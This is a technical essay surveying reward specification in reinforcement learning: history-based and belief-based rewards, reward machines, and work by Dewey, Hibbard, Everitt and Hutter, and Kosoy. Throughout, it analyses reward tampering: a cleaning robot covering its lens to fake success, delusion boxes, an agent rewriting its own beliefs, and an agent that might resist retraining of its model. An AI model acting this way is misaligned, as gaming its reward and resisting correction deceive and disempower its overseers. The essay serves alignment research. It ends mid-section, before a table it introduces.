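*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) describes an agent whose utility function U takes as input the full history of its interaction with the environment. For each possible action, the agent predicts the histories that might follow, weights the utility of each by its probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This replaces the discounted sum of rewards in the square bracket of AIXI's rule with U(o₀a₁o₁…aₘoₘ), so the percepts no longer need to contain a reward. AIXI is the special case in which they do and U is their discounted sum.

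Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also has no reward channel to rewrite, yet it uses the delusion box because it judges its success from observations alone. A utility function that also takes the agent's actions as input can give a low score to any history in which the agent reprograms the box, provided the designer has anticipated this and can recognise the actions that reprogram it.

Others made the same change to AIXI soon afterwards. Alex Mennen's 2012 post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* describes one such variant, by a writer called Anja.

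### Goals that depend on what came before

Histories can be useful even when the agent sees everything. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study agents that observe the full state. They look for tasks that no Markov reward can express, where a Markov reward is one that depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but on nothing earlier. A task, for them, can take any of three forms:

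- A set of acceptable policies. The reward function should make all of these optimal and every other policy worse.
- A ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. A designer can use it to say which failures are worse than others.
- A ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. One example is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that to reach a subgoal in under twenty.

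For each form, they found an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures. In one counterexample, an agent moves between two states and has two actions, a₁ and a₂. The designer wants it to use each action in exactly one of the states, but doesn't care which action goes with which state. Similarly, a designer might want a robot to mop one room and vacuum the other.

Let V₁₂ be the return of the policy that takes a₁ in the first state and a₂ in the second, and so on for the other three policies. In the simplest case, the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. The return of a policy is then the sum of two parts, one that depends only on its action in the first state and one that depends only on its action in the second. It follows that

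V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

The designer wants both policies on the left to score higher than both policies on the right, which would make the two sums unequal. No Markov reward can produce this ranking, but a history-based reward can, by giving a reward of 1 whenever the action differs from the previous one.

A Markov reward also cannot express the task of moving across a grid in a constant direction, when any of the four directions is acceptable. If the state is only the agent's position, all four directions must be equally good in every square, so an agent that keeps turning earns as much reward as one that goes straight.

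These results are compatible with Turner's claim that in fully observable environments there are Markov rewards whose only optimal policy is a desirable one. (The theorem he relies on assumes a finite, deterministic environment.) Turner wants one good policy, while Abel and colleagues' examples involve a set of good policies that the reward must treat alike. If the designer of the two-state example settled for one of the two acceptable policies, rewarding the right action in each state would be enough.

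Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a Markov reward for a task or reports that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each of them is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these visit rates, so the designer's requirements become linear equations and inequalities. A standard solver can handle these efficiently if the rewards are allowed to be any real numbers.

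They used this algorithm to test how common the inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. The environments were tiny and the tasks random, so we can learn little from the exact shares about the tasks people care about, but the results suggest that the counterexamples are not rare exceptions.

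Uncertainty about the environment adds a further problem. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a Markov reward in each of several environments even if no single reward function works in all of them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the algorithm to test the designer's description of the state, which may be too poor for the task if the algorithm finds that no reward function exists.

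Another remedy is to use several Markov rewards together. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to pick out a set of acceptable policies. It also proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the two-state example, one reward might count uses of a₁ and another might count uses of a₂, and the designer could accept the policies that score on both. This keeps each reward simple, but the agent no longer has a single number to maximize.

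### Reward machines

Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards out of their study for several reasons, including the number of possible histories. Under its original rules, the cleaning robot can produce four pairs of action and image in a day: Clean with either image, Cover with a clean-looking one and Idle with a dirty-looking one. Over ten days, that makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories. Nobody could fill in a reward table that large by hand, and a learning agent would rarely encounter the same history twice.

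Most useful history-based rewards need only a short summary of the past. A reward machine stores this summary as its current internal state, which is one of a finite set. It begins in a given starting state. At each step, detectors turn the latest action and observation into a few yes-or-no labels, such as "the agent pressed the button". The machine then uses the labels and its current internal state to select the next state and set the reward.

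The robot whose picture stays on the lens needs a machine with only two states:

| Internal state | Action and image | Reward | Next internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens clear | Clean, "looks clean" | 1 | Lens clear |
| Lens clear | Clean, "looks dirty" | 0 | Lens clear |
| Lens clear | Idle, "looks dirty" | 0 | Lens clear |
| Lens clear | Cover, "looks clean" | 0 | Lens covered |
| Lens covered | Clean, "looks clean" | 0.8 | Lens covered |
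| Lens covered | Cover or Idle, "looks clean" | 0 | Lens covered |

This machine gives the same rewards as the history-based function described earlier, for any number of days.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares reward machines with other ways of stating a goal. Reward machines can reproduce any evaluation of policies that a Markov reward can. But linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements with "always" and "eventually", can express some rankings of policies that neither of them can, because a discounted return changes smoothly as the policy changes, while some goals are all-or-nothing. Suppose the designer insists that the robot must never cover the lens, however long it runs, and considers all robots that eventually cover it equally bad. A robot that covers the lens with probability p each day is certain to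 cover it eventually, even if p is one in a million. All robots with p above 0 therefore rank equally, below the robot with p = 0. A discounted return can't produce this ranking, because if it changes smoothly and is the same for every p above 0, it must also be the same at p = 0.

A reward machine can also serve as the agent's memory. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that can see only the room it is in. If it presses a button in one room, a cookie appears at random in either a red room or a blue one, and the agent gets 1 point for eating it. A machine with one state gives the right rewards, since it only has to detect when the agent eats the cookie, but it doesn't help the agent remember where it has looked. A machine with four states does, because it records whether there is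 no cookie, a cookie in the red room, a cookie in the blue room, or a cookie that could be in either.

They call a machine perfect if its state, together with the latest observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history would. A perfect machine exists for any POMDP in which the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, provided the machine has suitable detectors. An optimal policy based on a perfect machine's state is also optimal for the POMDP. Their program uses records of the agent's experience to search for such a machine. In three small partially observable environments, agents that learned a machine this way did much better than agents trained with several standard methods that use neural networks as memory.

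*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) separates the memory needed to determine rewards from the memory needed to predict observations. In its example, an agent gets a reward for sitting on a sofa after it has visited a toilet, and it needs a key to enter the room with the toilet. The smallest correct reward machine remembers only whether the agent has visited the toilet. The agent also has to know whether it has the key, but this affects where it can go, not what reward it gets. Wu and colleagues therefore infer a second machine, the transition machine, which predicts the next observation.

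Wu and colleagues' algorithm first builds a tree that reproduces all the recorded experience, then merges branches whenever the merger is consistent with the data. On a 4 × 4 grid it took 3.9 seconds, while the two methods they compared it with took about 5,500 and more than 6,000. On a 5 × 5 grid it took 56.1 seconds, and both other methods ran out of time. In a 25 × 25 environment, it found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. A standard learning agent that used these two machines as its memory found the optimal policy. When the algorithm couldn't use the transition machine while inferring the reward machine, and had only 1,000 records, the reward machine grew to 218 states.

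The method has so far worked only in deterministic environments, which excludes a robot whose cleaning fails one day in five. Even a faster version would only find a compact description of whatever rewards the environment has been giving, because both teams infer their machines from records that already contain rewards. If a program has been rewarding the robot for clean-looking images, the inferred machine will reward Cover.

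### Histories that break off

Dewey's utility function has to grade every history the agent considers possible. For an agent like AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs, some of these histories come from programs that predict, say, the first thousand percepts and then produce nothing more. No algorithm can filter out all such programs. Wyeth and Hutter examine how to assign utilities in this situation.

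When such a hypothesis gives a history a probability of 0.5, the probabilities of all possible next steps might add up to only 0.4. The missing 0.1 is called the semimeasure loss. An ordinary sum of rewards hides this problem because it counts rewards that never arrive as zero by default. A general utility function has no such default, so the designer has to decide what the missing probability means.

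One interpretation of the missing probability is that the interaction ends, perhaps because the agent dies. The designer then has to give a utility to each finite history as well as each infinite one. The other interpretation, which Wyeth and Hutter consider just as natural, is that the hypothesis doesn't predict what comes next, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. In this case they calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, which amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation.

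Their example of a "perilous" environment can show how much this matters. Action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but half the time the interaction breaks off before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t count for 2⁻ᵗ of their face value. If a break means death, the values are:

- always action 1: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1
- always action 2: 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The agent should play safe. But if a break means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step, since this environment has no lower reward. The Choquet integral is then higher than the ordinary value, as Wyeth and Hutter note. It is 4/3 for always choosing action 2, so the agent should now take the risk. The two interpretations would agree if the lowest possible reward were 0.

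Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and don't settle which is right. They know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of death, and they admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. The agent's best action can depend on a convention about predictions that nobody would think of as part of the goal, which is uncomfortable for a designer.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that some utility functions on infinite histories have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent gets a single reward, the first time it takes a certain action, and that this reward is 1 − 1/t if it acts at step t. The reward is 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. To rule out such cases, they require utility functions to be continuous, and they prove that an optimal policy then exists.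 Continuity means that as a history gets longer, what happens later can change its utility less and less. Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet this condition. A function that equals 1 if the room is clean on infinitely many days and 0 otherwise does not, because after any finite number of days its value still depends entirely on later days.

### A reward for any behaviour at all

The main objection to history-based rewards comes from the same freedom that makes them attractive. Any policy that picks a definite action for every history is optimal under a reward function that gives 1 whenever the agent's action matches the policy's. For example, suppose a robot covers its lens on the first day and idles for the next nine. A function that gives a point for each of these choices scores the robot 10 out of 10, although the designer's score for the same ten days is 0. Dewey himself noted that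 every agent is a utility maximizer under some function of this kind.

The construction can't make a randomized policy the only best one. The coin-tossing robot's return, for instance, is an average of the returns for fixed schedules of Cover and Idle, so at least one of those schedules does at least as well. Even with this small limit, a designer can conclude little from the existence of a suitable reward function.

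The objection became well known through a debate about coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will suffer avoidable losses. If it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, someone can charge it a penny for each swap until it has its original fruit back and less money. An agent that avoids all such losses must behave as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. Some people concluded that highly capable AI systems will pursue goals, and so will be dangerous if those goals differ from ours.

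Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the conclusion doesn't follow. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a response to his post, summarizes his reasoning in two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximizing a utility function therefore doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the first premise with a creature that twitches on the ground. Its utility function might return 1 if the creature does exactly what it in fact does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise says that any observed history of behaviour fits a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

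Even the money pump argument loses its force if preferences can be about histories. In an example from AI Impacts, an airline gloats that it has pumped a passenger for money, and the passenger isn't worried. Someone who pays to fly out and back ends up in the same place with less money, but may have wanted the trip. Similarly, the agent that keeps swapping fruit might enjoy swapping.

For a designer, the objection means that having the right optimal policy is too low a standard for calling a reward function correct. A reward for following the right policy adds no information if the designer already knows that policy, and doesn't help them find it if they don't. The reward for each attempt at Clean is of this type, so it fails once a better cleaning method becomes available.

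Agreement with the designer's judgement is a harder standard of correctness to meet. The function that rewards covering and then idling disagrees with the designer on nearly every history, while the one that gives 1 for a clean-looking image after the action Clean agrees on all of them. Both take the same kind of input, so the difference must come from the designer's knowledge of how the actions and the camera relate to the room.

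Shah's critics mostly accept his logic but doubt how much it achieves. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace argues that coherence arguments still imply a force towards such behaviour. This is most plausible for a system that already cares about outcomes to some extent. If it notices that two of its plans undo each other, it has a reason to fix the conflict, but no similar reason to start valuing its own twitches. But much of the force then comes from the system's existing concern for outcomes, which the coherence arguments don't supply.

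We can give the claim more content by asking how long the utility function is. "One point for each clean room" is short, and it produces sensible behaviour in many different rooms. A function that rewards ten years of particular twitches has to list them, so it is about as long as a direct description of the behaviour. We therefore learn something when a short utility function explains a complicated policy. A weakness of this test is that "one point for each clean-looking image" is just as short, but it leads the robot to cover its lens.

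Another option is to restrict what the utility function may distinguish. Nobody cares about the exact order of a creature's twitches, so we could prevent the function from singling out one sequence by requiring histories that differ only in that order to have the same utility. For the cleaning robot, we might require any two ten-day histories with the same number of clean days to have the same utility. If more clean days are always better, cleaning every day is the only optimal policy, and a reward for covering and then idling breaks the rule. But the number of clean days is a fact about the room, and the designer can work it out from the robot's record only by knowing what each action does to the room and to the camera.

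## The case for rewarding the hidden state

Since the number of clean days is a fact about the room, a designer might prefer to define the reward on the room itself instead of on the robot's record. People's wishes are often about the world itself rather than what they observe of it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation. She wants to save someone in Africa, though she will probably never see the result. A forged letter of thanks might please her as much as a real one, but it wouldn't fulfil that wish.

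Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes that they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs, and his observations matter only as evidence of how they are, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him.

A state-based reward expresses such wishes directly, but the cleaning robot can't see the state and has to estimate this reward from its history.

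### From the state to the belief

The natural estimate is the belief-based reward, the average of R(s) under the current belief:

r(h) = E[R(s) | h] = Σₛ Pr(s | h) R(s)

For the cleaning robot, r(h) is simply the probability that the room is clean. On average, the robot loses nothing by using it. Take any policy, and let Pr(h) be the probability that the policy has produced history h by a certain step. The expected belief-based reward at that step is

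Σₕ Pr(h) r(h) = Σₕ Σₛ Pr(h) Pr(s | h) R(s) = Σₛ Pr(s) R(s)

The last equality holds because Pr(h) Pr(s | h) is the probability of both h and s, and summing it over all histories gives Pr(s). The result is the expected state-based reward. Since the two rewards have the same expected value at every step, their expected sums are also equal, with or without discounting, and the same policies are optimal for both.

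The derivation assumes the policy chooses actions using only the history, so the actions carry no further information about the state. It also assumes that the belief and the average use the same probabilities. A robot with a different prior would have a different r(h), and possibly a different best policy.

### Two commands with unknown effects

Suppose the robot has two commands, A and B. One of them is Clean and the other is Cover, but the robot doesn't know which is which, and it gives the two possibilities equal probability. On the first day it chooses A, and the image looks clean. This had probability 0.8 if A is Clean and probability 1 if A is Cover, so Bayes' rule gives

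Pr(A is Clean | A, "looks clean") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4/0.9 = 0.444

If A is Clean, the camera shows the real room, so the room is clean. If A is Cover, the room is dirty. The belief-based reward for the day is therefore 0.444.

If the same thing happens n days in a row, the reward for the latest day is 0.8ⁿ/(0.8ⁿ + 1):

| Consecutive days of A with a clean-looking image | Reward for the latest day |
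|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.390 |
| 5 | 0.247 |
| 10 | 0.097 |

The latest observation is the same in every row, so an observation-based reward would be too. The belief-based reward falls because an unbroken run of clean-looking images is suspicious. A robot that was really cleaning would get ten in a row only about 11% of the time.

If the robot saw a single dirty-looking image after A, it would know that A is Clean, because only Clean can produce one. It would earn 0 for that day, but every later day of A with a clean-looking image would earn 1.

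We can check the derivation on the tenth day for a robot that always chooses A. With probability 0.554, it gets ten clean-looking images and earns 0.097. With probability 0.346, it gets a dirty-looking image on at least one earlier day and a clean-looking one on the tenth, and earns 1. Otherwise it earns 0. The average is 0.554 × 0.097 + 0.346 × 1 = 0.4. This matches the designer's expected value, since A is Clean with probability 0.5 and, if Clean, works with probability 0.8.

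The robot's best policy is to switch commands after every clean-looking image until it sees a dirty-looking one, and then to keep using the command that produced it. Over ten days, this gives the designer an expected 5.58 points, compared with 4 for always choosing A. A robot that gets 1 point for each clean-looking image instead sticks with a command while the images look clean and abandons it for good after the first dirty-looking one. That policy gives the designer only about 1.8 points, because the robot gives up the command that cleans as soon as it finds out which one it is.

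### Utility functions on a learned model

In this example, the robot knew everything about its environment except what the two commands did. Hibbard wanted an approach that would also work for agents that have to learn their model of the world. In response to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, he proposed that the agent first infer a model from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the model's internal states.

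The model, q, is a program that may use random choices. Like AIXI, the agent favours short programs. It picks the one that maximises Pr(h | q) × 2 to the power −|q|, where |q| is the program's length. The utility of a history is then

u(h) = Σ_z Pr(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states. This is the belief-based reward again, with states that come from a learned model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), in a later account of the same proposal, points out that such a utility function has to depend on the entire history, because the model does.

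Hibbard works through two small environments with a delusion box. In the simpler one, a hidden variable is randomly set to true or false every four steps and stays the same in between. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the box to choose its own observations, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to use the box.

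In the other environment, the agent has to match a variable it never sees. Three hidden variables cycle through seven configurations, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step, and the agent observes two of the variables. If it replaced those two observations with fake ones, it could continue the cycle from memory for a while, but it would miss the next disturbance.

In both cases the agent avoids the box because it needs information. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe it. The cleaning robot has a second reason that doesn't depend on information. Once it knows that Cover leaves the room dirty, it expects a reward of 0 for covering the lens, whatever the camera shows. But if it could clean the room and hang the picture on the same day, and didn't need the images, it would have no reason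 to avoid hanging the picture. Its designer might still object if the camera was the only way to check the robot's work.

Choosing a single most probable model can also lead the robot to misjudge value. Suppose the robot treats "A is Clean" and "A is Cover" as two separate models of equal length. After one clean-looking day of A, "A is Cover" is more likely, with a probability of 0.556, so the robot would value the day at 0 instead of 0.444. The derivation above averages over everything the agent is uncertain about, so it applies here only if the chosen model includes both possibilities.

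The designer also has to write the utility function before the model exists. Hibbard suggests including a specification, such as a description of a person called John Smith, which the agent later matches to something in its model. The agent might then get a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification may match nothing, or several things, and the match may change as the model does. Hibbard accepts that the method fails if the designer knows nothing about the environment, but he expects designers of agents for the physical world to know enough. He supports his claim that such agents avoid self-delusion with the two examples, not a general proof.

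### Tampering with the reward function's input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) treats the problem with the camera as one form of reward tampering. An agent tampers with its reward when it changes its objective to fit the world, instead of earning reward in the usual way by changing the world to fit its objective. It could alter the reward function, the feedback that trains the function, or the function's input. A self-driving car would be altering the input if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

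Saying exactly when an agent has tampered with the input is harder than it seems. Cover changes the relationship between the image and the feature the designer cares about, the condition of the room. It leaves the relationship between the full state and the image unchanged, because a camera shows whatever is in front of it, even a picture. Everitt and Hutter therefore define tampering with the input as pushing the relationship between the image and the feature outside its intended range. Turning the camera would also change that relationship, but a designer would usually allow the robot to do that.

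They analyse the problem with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what, and mark the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can have a reason to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that variable, to a reward. With an observation-based reward, the cleaning robot's diagram contains two such paths:

- action → room → image → reward
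- action → lens → image → reward

The designer wants the robot to use the first path, but the second works just as well. If the reward depends on the room instead of the image, the arrow from image to reward disappears. The lens can then affect the reward only by a longer route:

- lens → image → robot's next action → room → reward

This route passes through the robot's own later decision, so the image matters only because it helps the robot decide what to do. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the lens clear but no reason to fake the image. This kind of diagram shows which incentives are possible, but not how strong they are or whether a trained agent will act on them.

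Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a grid on which an agent should move diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In the later version of the example, the agent sees four squares, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal. By visiting a special square, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view. To get the highest reward, it fills all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal. If the agent shares a camera with the reward function, it loses its own view of the grid by doing this, but if the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can fake that camera's view and still see where it is going.

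The 2019 version proposed basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the state, as Hibbard had. The 2021 revision, which added Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors, lists two solutions and is more careful about both. The first is a history-based reward function that rewards the agent only while it follows a policy that reliably does the task. On the diamond grid, that policy is to step up, step right and stop. The revision calls this solution conceptually simple but perhaps impractical.

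The second solution, the belief-based reward, works provided that the reward function can read the agent's belief correctly and the agent's observations sometimes show whether it is making progress. Even then, a history-based reward can express any task that a belief-based one can. The revised version leaves the question of which kind is easier to design or train to experiments. The practical advantage of the belief is that it condenses a long record into whatever the agent uses to plan.

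### Rewards that no observation reveals

Sometimes the history contains no information about the reward. Kosoy gives an example with three states, with rewards 1/2, 0 and 1. The agent starts in the first state and has two actions. One always leads to the state with reward 1 and the other always leads to the state with reward 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The agent knows each state's reward and can't make an irreversible mistake, but it can never learn which action is better because every state produces the same observation.

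The cleaning robot would be in the same position if someone improved its brush so that Clean never failed. Both A and B would then produce a clean-looking image every day. The robot's belief-based reward would stay at 0.5 however long it experimented.

The example matters because learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret. This is the difference between the expected return of an agent that knows the true environment from the start and the expected return of the agent that has to learn it, averaged over the prior. With even odds on the two possibilities in Kosoy's example, the returns are:

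- for any agent that doesn't know which action is better: (1/2) × 1/(1 − γ)
- for an agent that does: 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ)

For a discount factor γ of 0.9, the learning agent's expected return is 5 and the other agent's is 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. But if we replace the true reward with the belief-based reward, which Kosoy calls the "perceived effective reward", every step earns 1/2 whatever the agent does. Both agents now get 5 and the regret is 0. The replacement leaves the learning agent's expected return unchanged, but makes it look as if the agent has solved a problem that it cannot solve.

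The replacement changes the regret because the better-informed agent now earns rewards based on a less-informed agent's beliefs. Suppose the cleaning robot, with its original brush, has one day and two commands. Under the true reward, an agent that knows which command is Clean uses it and expects 0.8, while an uninformed agent expects 0.4, so the regret is 0.4. Under the belief-based reward, a clean-looking image earns 0.444 after either command. The informed agent expects 0.8 × 0.444 = 0.356 from Clean and a certain 0.444 from Cover, so it covers the lens instead of cleaning, and the regret falls to 0.044.

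This is consistent with the earlier derivation, which assumed that the agent's choices depend only on the history used to calculate the belief. The informed agent violates that assumption. The same thing could happen in practice if one part of a system calculated the reward from an outdated belief while another part chose actions using more information.

### Experiments that reveal the reward

Kosoy attributes the problem in her example to assigning rewards to states that are only labels in a model. She would instead assign them to what a state implies for the agent's future observations. An "instrumental state" consists of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe under every course of action it might take from then on. Two states with the same probabilities count as one and must have the same reward.

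An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must be continuous and respect mixtures. For example, if a state is observably the same as a coin flip between two other states, its reward must be the average of theirs. Kosoy proves that for every such function there is an experiment that estimates it. The experiment consists of a policy that is certain to stop eventually and a score for the resulting record. The expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, any such experiment with bounded scores defines an instrumental reward function.

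The agent doesn't have to run the experiment at every step, and sometimes it shouldn't. Kosoy imagines an agent that pulls levers on the outside of a closed box to make paperclips inside it. The agent can open a shutter to look in, but opening it makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent should open the shutter now and then to learn how the levers work, and otherwise keep it closed. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, similarly starts from the fact that agents often can't observe their rewards, and mentions agents that have to ask someone for them.

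The reward for a clean room is not an instrumental reward under the robot's original rules. The room is dirty again every morning, so a clean evening and a dirty one lead to the same future observations. If the room stayed clean overnight, the robot could look in the morning to find out whether the room had been clean the evening before. Because the room doesn't stay clean, the reward function also needs the history.

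Kosoy allows for this with "semi-instrumental" rewards, which depend on both the history and the current instrumental state. With the original brush, the robot can then estimate its reward after a day of A and a clean-looking image. It uses A once more and gives itself a score of 5 if the new image looks dirty and 0 if it looks clean. If A is Clean, the dirty image has a probability of 0.2 and the average score is 1. If A is Cover, the score is always 0. These averages equal the true rewards for the day before. One trial gives a poor estimate, but repeating the trial makes it more reliable. With the improved brush, neither this experiment nor any other can estimate the reward.

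The extra freedom brings back an earlier objection because, as Kosoy notes, a semi-instrumental reward can make any policy optimal, whatever the prior. She therefore considers the narrower class, whose rewards depend only on the environment's state, arguably a better model of goal-directed behaviour. But the narrower class seems to leave out some reasonable goals too. A bodyguard robot, for example, might have to sacrifice itself to protect someone, and its reward would then depend on events it could never observe.

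She also proves that an agent can learn such rewards in a simpler setting, where it sees the full state but doesn't know what the state means. In her example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it has to experiment to find out whether gold is heavier. As the agent plans further ahead, its average regret per step shrinks towards zero, roughly as the cube root of 1 − γ. The upper bound on its regret is higher if the experiments take longer.

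### Rewards and predicted observations

Baisero and Amato found a closely related condition for finite POMDPs while studying predictive state representations, which use predictions about tests instead of hidden states. A test is a series of actions and observations, and its outcome vector lists, for each hidden state, the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A linear reward function on the predictions can reproduce the POMDP's rewards if and only if, for each action, the list of rewards across hidden states is a weighted sum of outcome vectors.

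In the example of the robot with two commands, the two relevant hidden states are "A is Clean" and "A is Cover". The expected rewards for using A in these states are (0.8, 0). The test "use A and get a dirty-looking image" has the outcome vector (0.2, 0). Multiplying this by 4 gives the rewards, so the condition holds for A, and by symmetry for B. With the improved brush, the rewards for A become (1, 0), but every test has the same probability in both states. Any weighted sum of the outcome vectors then has two equal entries and can't be (1, 0), so the condition fails.

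Baisero and Amato checked 63 standard problems, 60 of them from a public collection, and found that 8 failed. They then asked whether the closest linear approximation would be good enough. In the corridor problem described earlier, the predictions don't show whether the agent is carrying a load. The true reward at each end is 1 or 0 depending on whether it is, so the approximation gives 0.5 either way. With this approximation, the agent's best policy is to walk to one end and stay there.

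Baisero and Amato could compute stable policies for six of the eight problems, and they ran each policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. In the corridor, the policy based on the approximate reward earned an average of 0.6 on the true task, compared with 4.5 for the optimal policy and 1.2 for random actions. The approximate reward led to a worse policy in five of the six problems and made no difference in the sixth. When they extended the representation to predict rewards too, the resulting policies matched the optimal ones in all six.

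Eight of the 63 problems failed, which suggests that the difficulty is uncommon but not extremely rare. Researchers wrote these small problems by hand, so the share may be quite different in real agents' environments. The extended representation also needs the true rewards to begin with. It preserves a reward function already written on the hidden states, but it can't find one from observations alone.

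### Corrupting the belief itself

A reward that depends on the agent's belief seems to encourage a new kind of cheating. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for believing that the room is clean, it could try to change the belief directly. Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would let people believe that their world is perfect.

Suppose the robot has a fourth action, Rewrite, which leaves the room dirty but edits the robot's memory so that it is certain the room is clean. The robot could evaluate this action in two ways:

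- by its present belief about the future room: the room will be dirty, so Rewrite is worth 0
- by its future belief about the room: the robot will be certain that the room is clean, so Rewrite is worth 1

As long as the robot changes its belief only in response to evidence, using Bayes' rule and a fixed prior, the two methods give the same expected value, as derived at the start. Rewrite breaks this equality because it changes the belief without providing any evidence.

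In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter reply that all the agents they consider use the first method. Such an agent compares actions by what it now expects to happen in the world, so it gains nothing by deceiving its future self. It also has a reason to protect its memory, because a future self with false beliefs will make worse decisions. A designer could build an agent that valued its future mental states instead, and that agent would choose Rewrite.

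Hibbard proves that an agent won't change its utility function to one that is easier to satisfy, because it judges the change by the utility function it has now. The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. It applies to any utility function, so an agent would also keep a bad one. For instance, a robot that values clean-looking images would have no reason to start valuing clean rooms.

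These replies depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Everitt and Hutter restrict their claim to agents that plan with a model, and say the matter may be more subtle for model-free agents. Those agents learn from rewards without predicting the effects of their actions. A model-free robot that tried Rewrite and received a reward of 1 from its altered belief would probably learn to do it again.

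Planning agents have a related weakness. Their search for good plans may find one that the model wrongly predicts will go well. Everitt and Hutter regard this as a conflict between two parts of an agent, not as an incentive of the whole agent. They suggest it may be less dangerous than other kinds of tampering, because an agent with a faulty picture of the world is usually ineffective. That seems plausible for large errors, but an agent could be wrong about the condition of one room and competent at everything else.

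The revised version raises a problem that can occur even if the agent never alters its own memory. The belief-based reward function takes as input the numbers that represent the agent's belief, and further training can change what those numbers mean. One model might represent 90% confidence that the room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function still treats the first number as the probability of a clean room, it now rewards the robot for a dirty one.

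An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the retraining, even if the new model would be more accurate. Everitt and Hutter's revised version proposes an agent that plans as if its present model would guide all its later actions. Such an agent has no reason to protect or alter the model, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. But it may abandon its earlier plans whenever the model changes.

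Even if the model is stable, someone has to identify which part of it represents the room. The 2019 version warns that people may not be able to interpret the agent's beliefs, and that the agent may not represent the camera and the rest of the world separately. For the cleaning robot, the reward function would have to use the robot's belief about the floor and ignore its belief about the picture of a floor hanging over the lens.

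## Can a correct reward function be written down in advance?

With a belief-based reward, the designer still has to supply a prior over environments and some way of finding the room in whatever model the robot learns. The argument that nobody can do this in advance, for an agent that has to learn about the open world, rests on three premises:

1. The right reward for a history depends on which environment produced it.
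2. Some environments that call for different rewards produce exactly the same histories, so experience can't tell the agent which one it is in.
3. A reward defined on the hidden state would avoid both difficulties, but the designer has to name parts of a model that the agent hasn't learned yet.

If all three hold for a task, any reward program for it contains guesses, and people will never discover some of the wrong ones. They don't hold for every task. For example, people have written correct reward programs for chess.

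### One record, several correct rewards

Take the robot with two commands, A and B, one of which is Clean and the other Cover. Let p be the prior probability that A is Clean. After one day of A and a clean-looking image, the belief-based reward is

0.8p / (0.8p + 1 − p)

The table gives its value for three priors, and the value after ten such days in a row. The last column is for the improved brush, with which Clean never fails.

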